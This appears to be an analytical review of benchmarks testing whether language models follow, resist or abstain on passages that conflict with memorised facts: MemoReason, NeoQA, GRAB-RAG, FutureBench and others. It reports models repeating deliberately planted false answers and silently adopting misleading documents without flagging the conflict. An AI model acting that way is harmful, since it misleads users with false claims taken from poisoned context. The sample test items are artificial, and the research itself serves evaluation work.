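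The last passage describes what the Zogloxians would have done in a society they did not belong to. If anything, it implies that they did not fight for women's rights. It doesn't mention what they did fight for, so the correct reply is "None". The usual mistake was to ignore the condition and reply "Women's rights". About 95% of ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten passages were of this kind.

These errors can't come from memory, so they show that misreading alone can make a model over-answer. The passage contains a phrase of the right type next to words from the question, much like the plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0.

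The correct answer for the modal passage is more debatable. A person might sensibly reply "possibly women's rights", but these prompts asked for a span that answers the question, so "None" is the better reply.

The models' memory of real facts made these errors more common. The models abstained less often when the hypothetical statement concerned a true fact, such as what Wollstonecraft might have fought for, than when it concerned the invented Zogloxians. This was true even of models that memory had hardly affected on plain statements. Most models abstained more often when the statement concerned a false fact, which Basmov and colleagues describe as being "right for the wrong reasons".

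The sets match only loosely, because a person became a people and the answer remained a real phrase. Each set also has only 50 items, so one item changes the score by two percentage points.

### Instructions to ignore world knowledge

Basmov and colleagues also added an instruction to "ignore your own world knowledge" and answer only from the text. They chose the wording separately for each combination of model and prompt. The instruction raised scores on the rewritten passages for most models, but no model scored perfectly. Hypothetical statements remained harder than negated ones, and the score differences between true, false and imaginary facts shrank but did not disappear.

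Most models improved further with a second step, in which they were asked whether the passage contained evidence for their answer. If a model replied "no", its answer was changed to an abstention. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and harmed others.

The scores for these comparisons average over all the rewritten passages, so they don't show how much the instruction helped on the imaginary set alone. Models have no relevant world knowledge to ignore on that set, so a gain there would mean that the instruction made them read more carefully or abstain more readily.

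### How MemoReason matches real and invented versions

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, built a stricter match from longer documents. They started with 100 passages, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous topics, and wrote 12 questions for each. The process had four steps:

1. An AI agent marked every name, number and date in the passage and drafted the questions. Fifteen people checked its work and had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs.
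2. The researchers wrote rules that any replacement had to satisfy. For example, if a passage gives 9 injured and 5 dead among 14 casualties, the new numbers must also add up.
3. The agent proposed names of the same type as the originals. The researchers checked on Wikipedia and the web that the names did not exist.
4. A program chose new numbers and dates that fitted the rules and stayed fairly close to the originals.

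Each passage has ten invented versions, which gives 12,000 invented questions to compare with 1,200 real ones. Apart from the invented facts, the sentences stay the same, and so does the reasoning needed to answer. In one invented passage, a country named Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and forms its current government, the Sovereign Pact Stability Council, in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events.

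Each passage has four types of question, which are extractive (the passage states the answer), arithmetic, temporal and inference. Each type comes in three versions:

- **Variant:** the answer changes when the names and values change.
- **Invariant:** the answer stays the same.
- **Refusal:** the passage does not contain the answer.

The prompt follows the pattern of the example in the first section but has no worked examples. It asks for "only the shortest final answer" and uses "Cannot be determined" as the abstention string. The researchers scored replies by exact match and had a language model judge the rest. The judge's verdicts matched a person's on all 200 replies checked.

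### Results by type of question

The table shows the change in each model's accuracy, in percentage points, from the real to the invented version. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last column combines the arithmetic, temporal and inference questions that called for a refusal, and has no asterisks.

| Model | Arithmetic, variant | Temporal, variant | Inference, variant | Extractive, variant | Refusals |
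|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.2* | −6.7* | −9.6* | −3.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −4.7* | −7.4* | −11.8* | −7.8* | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −5.3* | −4.4* | −10.0* | −5.0* | −1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −4.8* | −4.8* | −11.3* | −7.0* | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | −6.5* | −2.6 | −10.4* | −5.4* | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.9* | −4.6 | −8.1* | −4.2* | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −4.1 | −12.6* | −1.9 | −0.4 |
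| OLMo 3 7B Think | −1.4 | −15.6* | −7.4 | −9.3* | −5.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −4.0 | −3.7 | −15.7* | −6.0 | +4.2 |

Every model did worse on the invented version of a document when changing the names and values also changed the answer. This was true for every type of question, though inference questions usually had the largest drop.

The extractive questions are closest to an ordinary grounding test, because the model only has to find the answer. All nine models were less accurate on the invented passages than on the real ones, six of them significantly so. Their scores, calculated from the number of failures, were 93–100% on the real passages and 87–96% on the invented ones. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 100% to 92.2%. A test that used only famous topics would have slightly overstated how well these models find answers in a passage.

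Accuracy dropped much less when the correct answer stayed the same. On these questions, extractive accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, and only three models had a significant drop on the combined reasoning questions. Models could also have used remembered facts on the real version of these same-answer questions, so part of the larger drop on variant questions may come from having to produce an unfamiliar name or number.

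### Refusals

If models over-answer mainly because they remember the missing fact, they should abstain more often on invented passages, where there is nothing to remember. The evidence is mixed. On the combined refusal questions, four models abstained more often with invented passages and five less often. OLMo 3 7B Think's abstention rate fell by 5.5 points, while the rates for OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Gemma rose by 4.2 and 2.3 points. The confidence intervals for these three changes exclude zero, but most changes on refusal questions were not significant.

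Tighidet and colleagues see weak, non-significant evidence that models are more likely to answer when they should refuse if the facts are real. The signs in the last column of the table don't support even this, though the results on the extractive refusal questions slightly favor it, with six models abstaining more often on the invented version.

Memory may still affect abstention despite this result. The researchers assumed that the models knew these famous topics, but did not test them on the refusal questions closed-book. If a model never learned the detail a question asks for, its memory is no more likely to lead it to answer the real version than the invented one. A better test would compare abstention only on questions whose real version the model can answer from memory.

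### Testing for copied answers

A model might do worse on invented passages because it gives the original answer from memory instead of using the passage. Tighidet and colleagues tested this by checking whether wrong answers to the invented questions matched the correct answers to the real ones.

For example, the Velanthor passage is evidently modeled on the article on France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded the Fifth Republic in 1958. The correct answer for Velanthor is 11 years, while an answer copied from the French dates would be 14. OLMo 3 7B Instruct replied 9, which is wrong but not copied.

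The "Shortcut Rate", their measure of copying, was 1.0–3.2% on reasoning questions and at most 1.0% on extractive ones. They describe it as a share of failures, but it is calculated as follows:

1. For each question, find the share of the model's wrong answers that match the real answer.
2. Count a question with no wrong answers as zero.
3. Average over all the questions.

Strong models rarely fail, so most questions contribute zero and lower the rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 325 times on 300 reasoning questions, each asked in ten invented versions, and had a rate of 2.0%. That rate could mean anywhere from about 6 to about 60 copied answers, or 2–18% of its failures. Six of the nine models also have a rate of exactly 1.0% on the 100 extractive questions, which would happen if all of a model's failures on one question matched the real answer, and a single faulty template could cause that.

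Even at the upper end, most of Claude's failures were not copies, so the researchers' main conclusion holds for Claude. Copying was also uncommon when the documents kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. In the four models tested this way, the rate on reasoning questions was 2.0–3.2%. But the test finds only final answers that match exactly. If a model used a remembered date and a new one in the same calculation, the test would miss the error, because the wrong answer would match neither version.

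### Whether invented text is harder for other reasons

Invented passages may be harder for reasons unrelated to remembered facts. A name like "Tarvien Molquesp", from the Velanthor passage, probably takes more tokens than a common name and is easier to miscopy. Mistakes in the replacement process also lower accuracy only on the invented passages. The models were probably trained on the exact text of the real Wikipedia passages, so they may have learned the wording as well as the facts.

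Tighidet and colleagues point out that some earlier studies compared invented passages with a different set of real questions, so either set could have been harder. Their matched templates address this problem, and their rules keep the numbers plausible. Annotators also softened descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter" that would clash with an invented name.

Several further checks bear on the odd names:

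- **Changing only the values.** With real names and new numbers and dates, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B lost 4.5 points on questions whose answers stayed the same. Odd names can't explain that. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, however, lost 3.8 points when only the names changed.
- **Replacing some of the entities.** If odd names were the whole problem, accuracy should keep falling as more of them appear. In six of seven models it was lowest with 50–80% of entities replaced, and then recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points. These recoveries are too small to settle much.
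- **Frequency of the names.** If familiarity helps, passages with more common names should have larger gaps. For OLMo 3 7B Think, the correlation was −0.10 and not significant, though all the topics were famous.

The gap also persisted when the researchers varied the randomness of the replies and the amount of reasoning. It is therefore unlikely to result from one particular setting, but these tests don't identify its cause.

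*SynthWorlds* offers a stronger check because its invented names look natural. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The instructions for generating MemoReason's names ban ordinary first names, which would rule out "Caleb". Gu and colleagues also had a model write new documents from a database of facts using the invented names, then substituted the real names to make a second version. The two versions differ only in their names, and neither copies an existing article.

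Six models answered 1,200 questions that each needed two to four documents. Without documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on token F1 with real names and almost zero with invented ones, so memory helped only with the real version. When the models received ten documents that included all the necessary ones, the gap disappeared or reversed.

Invented facts are therefore not necessarily harder to read about. This makes it more likely that part of the drop in MemoReason comes from its odder names or from the familiar wording of Wikipedia, although the models and questions also differ. A third version of each passage, about real but obscure people with ordinary names and facts unknown to the model, would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy stayed as high as with famous people, odd names would be the more likely cause of the drop.

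The gap in *SynthWorlds* returned when a search system had to find the documents. With a single search, GPT-5-mini's gap was 4.0 points wider than in the closed-book test. The search system found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented, so a test of reading should supply the passages directly.

### Inventing events as well as names

Even with the names replaced, a model could recognise France from a liberation, a short-lived republic and a new constitution. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses invented events as well as invented names. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional news stories of ten events each. After every event it proposed several incompatible continuations, and a program picked one at random to keep the story from drifting towards real events.

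The questions are multiple choice, with one correct answer, five wrong ones and an "unanswerable" option. Some are unanswerable because the researchers withheld a necessary article, and others because they contain a false or unsupported detail. In one story, a blogger questions whether a certification programme is robust enough to solve systemic problems. An unanswerable version of a question about this story asks what the blogger questioned about the programme's cost.

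Models often missed such mismatches and chose an answer when key evidence was absent. Like the errors about the Zogloxians, these errors can't come from remembered facts. A model can still choose an answer by ruling out unlikely options with common sense or by picking the one that shares the most words with the articles. But *NeoQA* has no version of its stories about real events, so it can't show how much more often models would answer when they should decline if they also remembered the events.

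Invented facts are unknown to a model only until it trains on them. Glockner and colleagues encrypted their dataset for this reason, and Tighidet and colleagues can generate new versions of theirs from the same templates.

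## Passages edited to support a wrong answer

An experimenter can also edit a passage about a real fact so that it supports a different answer from the one in the model's memory, as in the earlier example where Brahms dies in Leipzig. Researchers disagree about whether the model should follow the passage, give the true answer or abstain, so the same model can do well on one test and badly on another.

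### Entity substitution

The standard method is entity substitution, which replaces the answer wherever it appears in a passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program picked questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and swapped in another answer of the same type from the dataset. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

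The researchers trained T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters on Natural Questions and measured each model's memorisation ratio, a metric Zhou and colleagues later reused. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest. Much of the memorised information seems to have come from that training. In a related experiment, the ratio was 29.5% on training questions but 1.5% on questions whose answers never appeared in training.

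Longpre and colleagues treat the substituted answer as correct and object that abstaining "simply exchanges incorrect answers for no answers". They make an exception for nonsensical edits, such as replacing a date with a person's name, because these give a model good reason to doubt the passage. When a name replaced the number or date that answered a familiar question, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time.

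### Passages written from scratch

Replacing the answer in a passage often leaves clues to the original. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the edited passage names London as the capital of the USA and the Washington Monument as one of its landmarks. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the opposing answer. The models then chose between their remembered answer, the opposing answer and "Uncertain".

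The models followed these coherent passages far more readily. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9% when both supplied passages supported the opposing answer. Both models chose "Uncertain" less than 1% of the time, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge.

Many of the opposing passages were true, which weakens Xie and colleagues' warning that such models are easy to deceive. Without a passage, ChatGPT got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right, and when it was wrong, the researchers used the correct answer as the opposing one. For example, ChatGPT named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so following the passage was the model's best option.

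### Four contexts in GRAB-RAG

Neither experiment focused on abstention. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested whether models that abstain when evidence is missing also abstain when the evidence is wrong. Its benchmark, GRAB-RAG, takes 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions need facts from two passages. The paper tested three small models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

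Each question comes with four contexts of five passages each. In the table, a supporting passage is one the dataset marks as evidence for the answer. A distractor is a passage that the search system ranked highly but that doesn't contain the answer.

| Context | Passages | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five supporting | Answer |
| Degraded | Three supporting, two distractors | Answer |
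| Missing | Five distractors | Abstain |
| Misleading | One edited supporting passage, four distractors | Abstain |

Natural Questions has one supporting passage per question here and HotpotQA has two, so Setiawan repeated them to fill the slots.

For the misleading context, a program replaced the answer with something of the same type, as in this example from Natural Questions:

| | Text |
|---|---|
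| Question | Who is the president of India in present time? |
| Original passage | "Ram Nath Kovind took office as the 14th President of India" |
| Edited passage | "Jaime Jarrín took office as the 14th President of India" |

Jarrín is a retired baseball broadcaster. Even without the edit, the question would be flawed, because Kovind left office in 2022 and a model that correctly named a later president from memory would get no credit.

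The program found a clean edit for 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items. Setiawan inspected 200 of the edits and judged 59% fluent, 28% slightly awkward and 13% broken. In one broken passage, the Republic of Indonesia faces the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. Leaving out the broken edits barely changed the results.

The models replied in JSON, a structured text format, with four fields in a fixed order: a decision ("answer" or "abstain"), the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and brief reasoning. The software blocked any other output, so a model could not abstain in words that the scorer would miss.

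### Five abstention policies

Setiawan compared three prompts and two systems that also use a closed-book answer:

- **No notice:** the model answers using only the context. The reply format still lists "abstain" as a possible decision.
- **Notice:** the prompt adds that the model should abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information.
- **Reasoning:** the prompt asks the model to reason step by step about whether the context is sufficient.
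- **Answer comparison:** the model answers with the notice, then answers again with no passages. If the two answers differ, the system abstains.
- **Passage check:** the system gets the same two answers, and a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the closed-book one. If so, the system abstains.

In the last two policies, the first reply stands if the model abstains without passages or reports a confidence below 50.

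The table gives the percentage of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. The "missing" column is calculated from the published results for each model. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly with the notice and a supportive context, so the notice scores 0 there.

| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Abstained on a question it could answer |
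|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Notice | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Answer comparison | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Passage check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the notice, the models answered almost none of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. As Setiawan points out, such a prompt tests whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct, so a passage that names the wrong president still counts as sufficient.

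The notice also turned 378 answers on supportive contexts into abstentions, including 173 that had been correct. The two checks removed far more answers to supportive contexts. Compared with the notice alone, the answer comparison removed 58% of them, along with 68% of the answers to misleading contexts. The passage check was more selective, removing 31% and 66% respectively.

The statistic d′, calculated from the table, measures how well each policy separates misleading contexts from supportive ones. It is 1.2 with no notice, 1.0 with the notice, 1.1 with reasoning, 0.7 with the answer comparison and 1.2 with the passage check. None of the policies clearly improved on the plain prompt, and they mostly made abstention more common. With the notice, d′ between missing and supportive contexts is about 3.5. These values are rough because they come from averages and because the supportive column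 includes questions that the program couldn't edit.

The checks worked badly because the closed-book answers were poor. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions with edited passages, so a disagreement usually meant the closed-book answer was wrong. Setiawan confirmed this on Natural Questions by replacing Llama's closed-book answer in the passage check with the correct answer, which a working system wouldn't have. Needless abstentions on supportive contexts fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading contexts stayed near 7%.

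### Weaknesses in the design

Setiawan concludes that step-by-step reasoning adds little, but the JSON format made the models write their decision before their reasoning. FaithEval's test of reasoning had the same problem.

With the notice, the models answered 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that edits are easier to detect in HotpotQA because they often break a question's chain of facts. But many of the HotpotQA abstentions may simply be responses to missing evidence, because the questions need two supporting passages and the misleading context has only one. PFaithBench treats a context with one of its supporting passages replaced as insufficient.

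GRAB-RAG also lacks a context with the original passage among the same four distractors. On Natural Questions, the supportive context is one passage repeated five times, while the misleading context includes the edited passage only once. A model could therefore abstain on the misleading context because it overlooked that passage. Adding the missing context would show how many abstentions came from detecting the error.

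### What the models answered

Across all five policies, the models gave 2,350 answers when the context was misleading. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name or value, 4.3% were correct and 36.2% were something else. With the notice alone, 63% repeated the planted answer and 3% were correct.

The models had seldom learned the answer in training and were instructed to use only the context, so the low share of correct answers doesn't show that the passages often overrode what the models had learned.

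### Which reply counts as correct

GRAB-RAG tests whether the model detects unreliable evidence, so it counts any answer to a misleading context as a failure, even a correct one. FaithEval also has a set of passages with false claims, but according to *HalluLens* (2025), its answers should match the context even if they are factually wrong. A third scoring rule accepts only the real-world answer.

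The same replies score very differently under the three rules. The table uses Llama 3.1's replies to the 202 edited Natural Questions items, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | No notice | Notice | Answer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the planted answer | 113 | 102 | 7 |
| Gave the correct answer | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gave another answer | 48 | 45 | 12 |
| Abstained | 35 | 52 | 181 |
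| **Score if the planted answer is right** | 55.9% | 50.5% | 3.5% |
| **Score if abstaining is right** | 17.3% | 25.7% | 89.6% |
| **Score if only the real answer is right** | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Of the three prompts, the one with no notice is the best for following the context and the worst for abstaining. Adding the answer comparison reverses the order. All three prompts fail almost completely by the third rule.

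Each rule suits a different use. A company that has just changed its refund policy needs a model to follow the new document over what it learned in training. A reader asking about current events is better served by an abstention than by a false name planted in the passage. The instruction should specify which rule applies, but GRAB-RAG's instruction conflicts with its scoring, because a model told to use only the context, and to abstain only if information is missing, should answer "Jaime Jarrín".

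Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule is right everywhere, because the best reply depends on how often the passages are correct. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If a model knows nothing about the question and a share π of passages are right, following the passage has an expected score of π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1. This is better than abstaining whenever π is more than one half.

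If 95% of passages are right, for example, a model that follows them scores 0.9 per question on average, though it will repeat every planted answer. In a test set made up entirely of edited passages, π is 0 and abstaining always scores higher than following. Results from such a test set therefore give little evidence of which policy suits a system whose documents are usually right.

Pham and Tran tested this on questions whose context, a set of linked facts, was either right or wrong. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, methods that favoured the context or let the model choose scored 64 to 72 points on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Methods that relied on memory avoided the large losses but did much worse on right contexts. Their system takes π as a setting and did better across different mixtures of right and wrong contexts, but an operator would have to estimate π first.

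A model could also give an answer and report the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer unaided. Each model received a document supporting a wrong option and wrote a justification of two to four sentences before choosing. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would see.

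Luo and colleagues separate "silent adoption", where the model follows the document without comment, from "flagged adoption", where it follows the document but points out the conflict. Flagged adoption gives the user a reason to check the answer. A test that permits only a few words or NO ANSWER can't be used to distinguish the two.

### FutureBench

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) contains 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length: one supports the correct answer, one supports a planted wrong answer, and one lacks the answer. Lai and Huang score the tested model's replies against the real-world answer and separately record whether the model gave the planted one.

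Each model first answered without a passage, then with each passage under several prompts. These prompts all used NOT_SUPPORTED as the abstention string. One question asked whom Joe Biden picked to lead the US health department in December 2020, and the false passage named Julian Castro. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra with no passage. With the false passage, it answered Becerra under one prompt and Castro under another.

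These are the five main prompts that came with a passage:

| Prompt | Role of the passage | What to do if it conflicts with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One of two sources, and possibly incorrect | Give the answer the model believes |
| Passage-first | The primary source | Follow the passage |
| Verify | The primary basis, after a check that it is sufficient and trustworthy | Use memory only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims |
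| Soft | Something to weigh against memory | Prefer memory if the passage seems wrong |
| Adversarial-Aware | Possibly a deliberate attempt to mislead | Follow memory |

The next table compares Baseline with Verify. "Older" events took place between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' training data ended. "Recent" events took place between November 2024 and April 2026, after it ended.

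| Model | Gave the planted answer, older: Baseline → Verify | Gave the planted answer, recent: Baseline → Verify | Correct with a true passage, older: Baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
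| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% | Not tested |

On questions about older events, all five models repeated the planted answer more often when the prompt asked them to check the passage. The increase was larger on questions they could answer unaided. For o4-mini, it was 60 points on those questions and 41 on the rest.

Verify adds a check to Baseline, but it also drops the statement that the passage may be incorrect and no longer tells the model to give the answer it believes. Lai and Huang tried to separate these changes by running Passage-first, which gives the passage priority without a check, on 902 recent questions. In all five models tested, Passage-first produced more planted answers than Baseline, and Verify produced fewer than Passage-first. For o4-mini, the rates were 82.3% with Baseline, 97.3% with Passage-first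 and 95.6% with Verify. The check therefore seems to help slightly, while giving the passage priority causes the increase. The prompts also differ in other wording, so these estimates of the effects are approximate.

The loss of correct answers on true passages should be interpreted more cautiously. It came almost entirely from abstentions, which Lai and Huang count as lost answers. On recent events, all six models followed false passages more often than true ones under Verify. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave the planted answer for 89.0% of the false passages but the correct answer for only 63.4% of the true ones. The models could answer only 1–10% of these questions without a passage, so they should have followed true and false passages about equally often.

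The true passages may have stated their answers less clearly. An automatic check made sure that each one contained the correct answer, but a passage can contain the words of an answer without supporting it. Some of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable.

Adversarial-Aware worked better than Verify. On older events that GPT-5.1 knew about, Adversarial-Aware cut the model's rate of planted answers to 12.9%, from 33.1% with Baseline. In all five models, accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still gave the planted answer 75.2% of the time, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. A warning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and telling a model to rely on its memory is risky when the facts have changed since its training.

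### Larger models

Larger models are often less likely to follow a false passage when it contradicts a fact they learned in training, but there are exceptions. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores on FaithEval's false passages, where following the passage counts as success. Llama 3.1 scores 68.5% with 8 billion parameters and 55.2% with 70 billion, and GPT-4 Turbo scores 41.2%. But Gemma 2 scores 55.7% at both of its sizes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 73.9%, more than most of the small models. GPT-4 Turbo's low score could be a strength if the test rewarded true answers instead.

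The plausibility of the passage also matters. Luo and colleagues found that models followed the document in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, and they suggest that FaithEval's claims are too obviously false. Xie and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting crude substitutions, but with coherent passages, Llama 2's memorisation ratio was similar at 7 billion parameters (2.6%) and 70 billion (3.0%).

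FutureBench can't isolate the effect of model size, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models, but it does show how much the results depend on what a model knows. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer about half as often as GPT-4.1-mini on older events, and almost as often as GPT-4.1-mini on recent ones. Knowing more facts only partly explains the difference, because on the older questions that each model could answer unaided, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 33% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1-mini.

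These rates are higher than many in GRAB-RAG, but that doesn't mean small models are safer, because GRAB-RAG placed the edited passage among four distractors while FutureBench supplied the false passage alone. Running both groups of models on the same contexts would show whether small models abstain more often or just overlooked the edited passage more often.
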